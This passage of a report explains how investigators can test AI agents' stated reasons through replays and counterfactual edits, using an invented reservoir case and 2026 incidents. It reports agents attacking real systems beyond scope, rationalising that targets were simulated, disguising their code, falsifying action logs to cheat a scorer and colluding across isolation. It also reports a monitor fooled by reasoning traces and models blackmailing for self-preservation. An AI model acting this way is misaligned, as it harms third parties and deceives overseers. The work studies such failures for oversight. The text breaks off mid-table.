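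Traces are also good evidence of what a system knew, in this case that the deputy could sign. The body should still check the text the model received for the source of such information, because models sometimes invent facts that happen to be true. But the absence of a fact from the trace doesn't show that the system lacked it. If the trace had never mentioned the deputy, the system might still have had the name and used it, just as the FACE-Eval models used what their tools returned without mentioning it.

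The working needed to reach the decision comes next. Suppose the trace calculates over a dozen steps that the gates should open to 40%, and the log shows a command for 40%. If engineers confirm that this model cannot do such a sum without writing it out, the body can reasonably accept that the written calculation produced the command. If the log shows 60%, or the trace contains an arithmetical mistake that did not affect the command, the figure came from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote down 16 for the side of a triangle and later used the correct value, 13, without comment, so it must have obtained the 13 through working it did not write down.

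Self-justification deserves the least weight. A system that acted to protect the people would write that lives were at stake, but a system that acted to protect the dam might write the same, so the statement is weak evidence of motive. It would be weaker still if the developer had used training that penalises awkward statements in traces. The body can still check whether lives were at stake. In this case they were, but only a test such as a replay with the valley empty could show whether the risk to life affected the system's decision.

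If the provider releases only a summary, an admission in it is still useful evidence, because whoever or whatever wrote the summary is unlikely to have invented it. But the summary will probably leave out the calculations, and if it doesn't mention the deputy or the dam's value, that is almost no evidence that the AI didn't consider them.

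## Replaying the decision to test the stated reason

In the invented reservoir case, the system wrote that lives were at stake and that no lawful option was left. This justification is the least trustworthy part of its trace and the part the ratifying body most needs to check. Replay can test it without relying on the model's own account. Engineers load the same version of the model and rerun the decision with the inputs it received that night, changing only one fact on which the stated reason depends. Because the model's output is partly random, they repeat the run many times and count how often it acts. If the fact was part of the model's actual reason for acting, changing it should change the count.

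### Three versions of the night

Suppose engineers restart the reservoir system at 01:00, with simulated gates and a simulated telephone, and run three batches of 100 replays. The first batch uses the unchanged record. In the second, the minister answers the phone and refuses to sign. In the third, the minister stays silent, but the forecast includes a notice that the emergency services have already evacuated the town below the dam, where the 500 people live. The counts are invented, like the rest of the case.

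| Version of the night | Gates opened, out of 100 | Fall from the unchanged record |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged record | 90 | |
| Minister answers and refuses | 85 | 5 ± 9 points |
| Town already evacuated | 30 | 60 ± 11 points |

The margins are 95% intervals. For two batches of n replays in which the gates open in shares p₁ and p₂, the margin is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With shares of 0.90 and 0.85, this gives 1.96 × 0.047, or 9 percentage points. With 0.90 and 0.30, it gives 1.96 × 0.055, or 11 points.

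The danger to the 500 people clearly made a difference, so saving lives was an operative reason. The lack of a lawful route was probably not one, because a system that broke the law only for want of a decision should have stood down when the minister gave one, and this system opened the gates 85 times against a direct refusal. The interval includes a fall of up to 14 points, so the refusal may have held the system back a little. If the rates stayed the same over 1,000 replays per batch, the margin would shrink to 3 points, and the effect would be real but small.

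The system's defenders could object that a refusal rules out the lawful option just as silence does, so the statement that no lawful option was left would still have been true. Another batch of replays could test this objection by having the deputy ring at 01:30 and offer to decide within ten minutes. If the system opened the gates without waiting, the objection would fail, because a lawful option would still have been open.

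When the town was empty, the system opened the gates in 30 replays, down from 90. That drop rules out the rival explanation that it would have opened them no matter who lived below, but in those 30 replays something other than the 500 lives was enough reason to open them. The system may have been trying to save the dam, or it may have doubted that everyone had left. Engineers could read the 30 traces for leads and then run a batch in which the dam is already due for demolition.

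They should also try changing both facts at once. If the danger to the people and the danger to the dam were each enough to make a system act, removing either alone would barely change the count, so both would look irrelevant.

The comparison depends on the unchanged batch. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 runs in which AI agents had failed at simulated office work, such as paying refunds. They asked 13 models to find the decisive mistake in each run and replace that one action. Before changing anything, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original exactly. They then compare each correction with replays of the agent's own action from the same point. When they replayed from a random step and corrected nothing, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected failures that tended to recur. Anyone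 who compared a correction only with the original failure would have credited the correction with those recoveries. At the reservoir, comparing the 30 openings with the single opening on the night would suggest that the evacuation prevented 70 openings in 100, but ten of those would not have happened anyway.

An operator could also replay twenty versions of the night and send parliament only the three that make the system look best. The ratifying body's inspectors should therefore decide the versions, their wording and the number of replays before the first run, and receive every result.

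### Changing the reasoning and changing the facts

Engineers can also keep the facts the same and remove a sentence from the model's reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with an invented scenario in which models blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 traces from each of four models, all of which led to blackmail. At each sentence, they had the model write the rest of the trace again 100 times and compared the outcomes.

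A model often repeats a deleted idea later, so Macar and colleagues kept removing each idea until it stopped coming back. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four removals, fewer than any other kind needed. Removing them completely barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The researchers suggest that the talk of survival was closer to a rationalisation than a cause.

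That conclusion goes a little too far, because removing a sentence tests only whether writing it mattered. A model could respond to a threat to itself without writing about it. If engineers deleted "lives were at stake" from the reservoir trace and the gates still opened 90 times, they would learn that the sentence didn't affect the decision, but the danger to the town might still have strongly influenced it. To test the effect of the danger, they have to change the facts the model receives.

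Investigators have replayed a real case of rule-breaking to test the model's stated reason. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a software project. The project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, but the model wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model at the point just before it submitted the code, using a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator then responded to the model's actions.

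The team also questioned the model separately about each version. After about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was outside the task. Its conduct did not change, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every replay. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. The belief that the target was simulated therefore seems to have had little to do with the attack, whereas an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. The trace alone would have suggested that the belief mattered more than the prohibition, because the model wrote so much about simulation.

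Five other models also frequently attacked in versions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This is a reason not to replace replays with interviews, since a model may give the correct answer without acting on it.

### Which step decided the outcome

A ratifying body may also want to know when the decision was made, because that affects who could have stopped it. An act is often settled at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to pay a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, pays and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the payment step would miss the earlier decision. Asking another model to read the transcript and identify the responsible step is unreliable, since the best accuracy Shah cites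 from a public benchmark is about 14%.

Shah's software restores the agent to the point just before a chosen step, has the same model take that step again, and runs everything after it many times. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's reply, edit the earlier history or substitute another model. The replays use imitation tools so that the refund isn't paid again.

Redrawing a step also redraws every random choice after it. An early step that had no influence can therefore appear important because the later, decisive step is redrawn too. Shah proposes naming the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, reasoning that the outcome was still open until then.

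Mahale builds on this method and separates two effects. To measure each one, engineers redraw one step many times, average the scores of the outcomes and subtract the score of the outcome on the night. For the first effect, every later step gets new random numbers. For the second, every later step keeps the random numbers it had on the night, so only the chosen step and its consequences can differ.

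Mahale's example has four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third steps are idle and influence nothing. The second retrieves information, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and produces the opposite value otherwise. The retrieval and both idle steps are equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1. The outcome is the average of the retrieval's value and the tool call's. In the recorded run, both values were 1, so the outcome was 1.

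| Redrawn step | Effect with new randomness afterwards | Effect with the original randomness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If engineers redraw the first idle step and everything after it, the retrieval becomes a new coin toss and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself gives the same average, so the idle step looks exactly as important as the decisive one. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain. If engineers keep the original randomness for the later steps when they redraw the idle step, the retrieval comes out as before and the measured effect is zero.

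An irrelevant step always has zero effect by this second measure, but a step with zero effect is not necessarily irrelevant. On one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One value is then 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whichever way the retrieval goes, and the retrieval's measured effect is zero. But if engineers hold the tool call at its recorded value and redraw only the retrieval, the average outcome moves by 0.25. The retrieval was affecting the outcome in one direction directly and in the opposite direction through the tool call. The two effects cancel exactly only when their weights are equal, but if they nearly cancel, the small difference could easily be lost in random variation. Something similar could happen at the reservoir if a worse forecast made the system readier to open the gates and also prompted it to ring the deputy.

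Replays can also misleadingly show no effect simply because the redrawn decision never changes. Suppose that in all 100 replays from 01:20, the system decided not to call the deputy. The replays would show no effect even if a call would have mattered. Engineers should report how often a redrawn step came out differently and, if it never did, run replays in which the system is made to call the deputy.

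Two sensible rules can disagree about the cause. Over 60 runs of the four-step chain, Shah's rule identified the tool call as the cause every time, while a rule that chooses the step with the largest effect under the original randomness identified the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale treats neither rule as wrong, because one finds where the outcome became settled and the other finds whose action made the difference. In the reservoir case, those might be the gate command at 02:10 and the decision at 01:20 not to ring the deputy. A parliament that asks engineers for "the cause" without specifying which kind it means could be given either one.

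Neither method has been tested much outside such constructed examples. Shah tested the software on artificial chains with a known cause, and Mahale specified a trial on a live system but could not run it.

### Acts spread over several agents

The reservoir system is a single agent, but an operator might divide the work among several. Suppose three interchangeable agents watch the dam, and each will send the gate command if the others do not. The gates open in 90 of 100 replays. Removing any one agent lowers that to 88, so each agent seems to account for just 2 openings, even though the gates never open when all three are removed.

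Sardianos and colleagues propose taking the number of openings that removing all the agents prevents, subtracting the total prevented by removing each agent individually, and dividing the difference by the first number. Here the result is (90 − 6)/90, or 0.93. A value near 1 means the combination produced the act and no single agent was decisive. If the agents instead worked in sequence, so that one read the forecast, one decided and one sent the command, removing any one of them would prevent all 90 openings. The result would be (90 − 270)/90, or −2.

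The comparison guards against what the team calls "attribution laundering", in which agents spread an act among themselves until none appears to have caused it. To find an individual's part, engineers remove one agent while keeping the others' actions as they were that night. If only one of the three agents at the dam sent the command, removing it while the other two stay idle would prevent the opening. The report should state how many agents the engineers had to hold fixed. If they find no cause, they may report only that they found none among the combinations they tried, and the team insists that this never exonerates an agent.

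A high score is not evidence of bad faith, because a backup that any careful engineer would give a dam's control system produces the same pattern as agents sharing out the blame. Nobody has yet calibrated the score on systems where the answer is known. A ratifying body would use it mainly to counter an operator's argument that nothing was at fault because no agent was indispensable. A score near 1 is a reason to look at whoever designed the combination.

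### Where replay breaks down

Replaying a decision requires the model version that made it. If the provider has retired that version, its successor's behaviour is evidence only about the successor. Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim where a provider may have changed the model without announcing it.

Some questions can still be answered from the log. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses small open models to trace an action back to the entries it was based on, without access to the model that acted. Different questions about the same action can lead to different entries. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the reason may lie in the company's policy, while the booking number came from the customer. The system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. The paper distinguishes this kind of tracing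 from finding causes inside the model. At the reservoir, it might show which forecast the gate calculation used, but it could not show whether the system would have acted without a forecast.

Even with the right version, the computation may not repeat exactly. Mahale cites a test in which engineers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The differences disappeared when they used software that removed the effect of grouping requests. This variation matters little when comparing 90 openings with 30, because it affects both batches, but it can hide a difference of one or two points.

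Effects that rely on keeping the original randomness are harder to measure. Once a changed fact alters the text, the model's probabilities for the next token change too, and the same random number may select a different token. Mahale tested this on artificial vocabularies of 32 tokens and found that when about 18% of the probability had shifted, reusing the random number selected the same token only 41% of the time. A technique that also uses the original run's probabilities raised this to 82%, but even then two texts would usually diverge within a sentence.

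Another weakness is that part of the replay has to be invented. Engineers can reuse the recorded gauge readings until the gates move, because river levels do not depend on who answers the phone. But there is no record of what the minister would have said after refusing. The batch with 85 openings tests only one imagined refusal. A minister who explained that engineers had just inspected the dam might have persuaded the system to wait. Testing several versions, written by people who know how the ministry works, would provide better evidence.

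Artificial edits can also make an influence look weaker than it is. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences they had written themselves or copied from other traces changed the models' decisions very little, and the models tended to ignore or quickly overwrite them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the same model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An evacuation notice for the reservoir replays should therefore look like a real one, come through the usual channel, and arrive before the system has written anything about the 500 people. Otherwise the model will be reading its own text that contradicts the notice.

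Finally, a model may detect that the emergency is not real. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often. In a related set of invented scenarios, it stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. Anthropic, which has replayed incidents involving its own models, is also cautious about how far simulation results carry over to the real world.

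A model that suspects the scenario isn't real may take less care over the town, or it may behave unusually well because it thinks it is being examined. The comparison might still be valid if suspicion were equal in every batch, but some edits look more like tests than others. For example, an edit in which a minister answers the phone at one in the morning and flatly refuses to save 500 people is a fairly obvious test of obedience. Engineers should count how often the model voices suspicion in each batch, though a model can be suspicious without writing so. The count may also become less reliable, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, models are losing several of the features that let people monitor them.

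### What replays can say about the night itself

Replay measures how the model tends to act in a given situation, but the ratifying body is judging one act. If the model opens the gates in 90 of 100 replays, its decision on the night of the flood was one draw from that distribution, and the count does not show what caused that decision.

The counts do, however, limit the share of openings that could have depended on the people. Suppose there are 100 possible nights, each with its own set of random choices. The gates open on 90 of them with people in the town and on 30 with the town empty. At most 30 of the 90 openings would have happened anyway, so at least 60, or 67%, depended on the people. At most ten of the 30 empty-town openings could fall on the ten nights when the gates stay shut with people in the town. At least 20 openings would therefore have happened either way, so at most 70 of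 the 90, or 78%, depended on the people.

If the replays resemble the real night, the chance that this opening of the gates depended on the danger to the town is therefore between 67% and 78%, subject to sampling error. More replays would make both bounds more precise but would not close the gap between them, because the gap comes from not knowing how the random choices in one version of the text pair with those in the other. An operator that had recorded the random choices could in principle narrow the range, if engineers could keep the two versions aligned for long enough. Replaying the model cannot show whether the dam would have failed with the gates shut.

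An inquiry into a minister's motive usually has less to go on than a probability of this kind. Replays can also rule out some excuses, such as the claim that the system acted only because nobody with authority would answer.

To decide whether to leave the system in charge, the body needs to know the system's disposition. The families are asking about one night, but the system's response to the next flood will be another draw from the same distribution. On the invented counts, parliament would be keeping a system that usually acts to save lives, that floods farmland in 30 cases out of 100 when the town is empty, and that overrides a minister's refusal in 85 out of 100.

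## What investigators of AI rule-breaking could establish in 2026

Nobody has yet investigated an AI administrator's emergency decision. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests run by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and investigators had to work out why. They had long reasoning traces and records of the agents' actions, and in all but the OpenAI case they could run the models again. A ratifying body in the invented reservoir case would be unlikely to have better evidence.

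### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic investigated four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real systems. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site and later got into a security company's database.

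On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents. It described them as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence for that belief came from its reasoning traces, in which Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the early analysis. The correction is more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest, since a configuration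 error is easier to explain to customers than an attack that resulted from the model's biased reasoning.

The July count of incidents was also wrong. Anthropic had used AI agents to search its records, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Staff discovered the gap because they were preparing files for an outsider, which is a good reason for a ratifying body to announce early that its inspectors will ask for all the records.

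### The same evidence seen one piece at a time

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. It showed each output that the model's tools had returned during the incident separately to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the trace from the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, or about 1%. It attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

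In one of those three places, the model noted that a website's defences looked like those on the real internet. In its next step it wrote that uploading its software to the real site would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, which nobody had asked the model during the incident. The model had also read instructions saying it had no internet access, so it would probably have interpreted the first signs of access differently from a reader who had not seen those instructions. But the instructions do not explain how it interpreted hours of contrary evidence. The test establishes that the model was able to recognise the signs, but not whether it did so at the time.

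Engineers could run the same test in the invented reservoir case by showing the contact list to fresh copies of the system and asking who can sign the order. If nearly all the copies named the deputy, the operator could not argue that the model was unable to understand the list. The body would still not know whether the system overlooked the deputy that night or avoided calling.

### Stronger signs and a plain statement

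Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the harmful software, with and without added signs that the target was real. The added signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of replays either way. In one replay it wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

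If belief in a simulation had been the reason for the attacks, they should have become rarer as doubts about the simulation grew. They did so only when the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, the model never continued on its original course, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the software. The belief therefore had some effect. The model seems to have needed some room to believe that the machine was simulated before it would attack, but very little was enough.

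A related experiment suggests that the timing of a reminder matters as much as its content. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When it had taken one more turn since the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity makes it more likely to continue.

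This may help explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, where the 16 signs that the situation was real were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's decisive line, by contrast, was in the latest tool output. In the reservoir replays, a minister's refusal at 01:10 might therefore affect the gate command at 02:10 much less than the same refusal at 02:09 would, so engineers should test both.

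### Questioning a model afterwards

Engineers can question a model as if they had interrupted it in the middle of its work, whereas an inquiry that questions a minister gets one account from memory. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a question, and collect many answers from the same version of the model. They do not add the answers to the original transcript, so they can repeat this at hundreds of points without one answer influencing the next.

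Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at different points whether its actions might affect real systems, and the answers depended heavily on the timing. Shortly after the model decided to publish the harmful software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by around action 250 of 1,881, and it was close to zero when the model published the software. It jumped back to about 40% after the testing software automatically replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary to save space. An investigator who asked only at the moment of publication would have concluded that the model had no idea it might do harm, nearly the opposite of what the answers from shortly after the decision suggested.

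The wording of a question also affected the answer. Models often replied differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the UK incident, six of seven models often attacked despite answering that an attack would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct when the team simply asked whether the person was real.

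Anthropic also varied who would supposedly read the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note that no operator would see. The company does not consider the effect large, but takes it as a sign that the model holds back concerns when writing to people. The word "private" may instead prompt the model to confess, in which case the gap shows that the answers depend on the audience but not which of them were sincere. The method may also become less effective, since later models could learn from published reports that investigators read the private notes.

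When the model did write that harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it retracted this and wrote that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that the target was real, then, when challenged, called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. The only thing that had changed was that the higher figure had become awkward. Anthropic concluded that at least one of two contradictory answers could not be an honest report. That may be slightly too strong, because people do sincerely change their estimates when questioned, but sincere revisions should not favour continuing so often.

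The company asked other models similar questions about Mythos 5's transcript. Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23% of answers, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged it nearly every time. Their answers are frank, but they are criticizing another model's work. If a successor to the reservoir system's model said that its predecessor had ignored the deputy, that would also be only an outside reader's opinion.

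Confessions also need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, said in 75% of answers that it had authority to enter a real company's system. The researchers then asked who had granted that authority, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not point to a grant. It conceded every time that it had no permission. The concession was correct, but the questions were leading, and a model inclined to agree with its questioner might have conceded whether or not it had permission.

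### Activations as evidence

Anthropic also used two tools to examine the network's activations, the numbers inside it. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary text, and a template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

The researchers used the lens to look for traces of words such as "perhaps" and "probably" in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated without expressing any doubt. These traces appeared at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched comparison text. The autoencoder indicated that the environment was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the trace explicitly called it simulated. Both results are what one would expect if the model had doubts it did not write down.

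Neither result is strong. The difference in the lens readings is small, and autoencoders sometimes make up content, so the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces such readings by mistake. In 4% of the answers where the model described its actions as harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these phrases may simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. The company calls the activation evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's words differed from its internal state.

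A ratifying body could use such evidence to decide what to test next. If the autoencoder produced a sentence about repair costs at the point where the reservoir system wrote about the 500 people, engineers would have a reason to run replays with the repair estimate removed. The sentence alone should not persuade a parliament that the system cared about the dam.

### A lucky stop and an untested permission

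In another incident, an internal research model at Anthropic attacked an outside system, recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When researchers replayed the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. On the original trace alone, its behaviour would look like good conduct and sincere respect for the rules.

Despite the low figure, the model could still have had a substantial chance of stopping over a longer run. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of a stop, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If the decisions were closely linked, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is nearer the truth. The target's real name did affect the decision. The model never stopped when researchers replaced the name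 with an invented one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Respect for real companies was therefore one reason the model stopped, but it did not reliably make the model stop. A parliament should ask for the same kind of replays before it treats an AI administrator's restraint in one emergency as grounds for trusting it in another.

Opus 4.7's explanation held up better under testing. In its trace, the model described the company it attacked as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the test network and shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model engaged the company's system fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in most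 of those replays the model only read material without changing anything. A firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief that it had permission therefore did affect its actions, but the belief was careless, since the model questioned its authority in only 1.5% of replays. A ratifying body might accept that such a system honestly believed it had permission and still condemn the act as reckless.

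### The limits of Anthropic's own inquiry

Anthropic listed several weaknesses in its methods. AI models graded most of the transcripts and answers, and staff could not check them all. The company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader should distort both conditions in much the same way. The replays relied on simulated replies. They also began partway through the incident, so a model may have misbehaved partly because the transcript already contained its earlier misconduct. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account.

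The company says it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more than replays and activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising because relying on the traces had produced the July mistake. It is more convincing as a description of the researchers' skills than of the evidence's reliability. A ratifying body testing an excuse would have learned more from the replays with altered evidence than from rereading the trace.

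The traces also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Inspectors who use AI to read an AI administrator's records should therefore have one AI read the trace and another read only the actions, then examine where the two disagree.

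None of these methods identified a single cause in training, but Anthropic's own records contained a likely contributor. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse in safety tests. It now regards dropping those exercises as a mistake. No trace could have revealed that decision, and a ratifying body would need access to the provider's documents and staff to find anything similar.

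Anthropic investigated its own products, and some of its conclusions are favourable to the company, such as its view that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. To allow others to check, it published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, which can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues is not a substitute for such findings, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

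### The British incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the institute ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a matching count of nine runs with unauthorised actions out of the 43 that used Mythos 5.

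The institute could establish these acts without having to trust the traces. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The project's maintainer refused the code, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The institute was more careful about the agent's state of mind. It wrote that its analysis so far gave a mixed picture, and that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic had confidently answered much the same question only days earlier and had to withdraw its answer, while the institute's report needed no such correction.

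In the British case, when somebody challenged the agent's code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it appear harmless. A human official who did this would be in serious trouble with an inquiry. But the cover-up is weak evidence that the agent thought the maintainer was real, because an agent that took the whole thing for an exercise would have had the same reason to deceive a fictional maintainer.

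In the October follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues made some progress by examining the quality of the reasons. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have left the same file. Mythos 5 made invalid arguments more often than any other model tested, and every invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

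Errors that all favour the same conclusion suggest bias, even if each could be an honest slip. The reservoir inquiry would need only the trace and competent readers to apply this test. If the trace contained five independent errors, and an honest mistake were equally likely to favour opening the gates or keeping them shut, the chance that all five would favour opening them would be 1 in 32. That would support a finding of biased reasoning, but it wouldn't show whether the AI was biased towards saving the dam or saving the people.

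### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the largest of these incidents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skill, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

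OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators were to have two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and each return improved the evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, with the full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

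The investigators still faced severe restrictions. OpenAI staff had disclosed that activity leading up to the breach began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the investigators could only examine the period from 26 June. They were also not allowed to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. Most importantly, they could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented investigators from replaying the model's actions or asking it follow-up questions. A ratifying body should ask for a dangerous model to be secured in a form that inspectors can still run under strict controls.

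Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI on the analysis. The AI readers missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have exaggerated how concerning it was. The investigators saw no evidence that their AI readers had deliberately lied, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

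In about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, an agent falsified entries about what it had done. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out because a good falsification would be hard to detect. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they thought would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

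The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning traces, in which they openly discussed plans to alter the record of their actions. The traces helped expose false entries in that record. A ratifying body would normally expect to do the reverse and check a trace against an action log, but that is safe only if the agent cannot tamper with the recorder.

The investigators could say more about the agents' knowledge and purpose than UK AISI had in August. The agents' instructions made clear which methods they could use. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but joined in because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and their main aim in the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so they could cheat it. The agents' messages to each other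 support this reading of the traces. These messages are harder to dismiss as excuses written for a later reader, because an agent that lied to the others about its aims would have spoiled the joint work.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others. They stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admitted that they had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting, though they stood by their findings.

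### Acts, knowledge and purpose compared

| Inquiry | What the agents did | What they knew | Why they did it |
|---|---|---|---|
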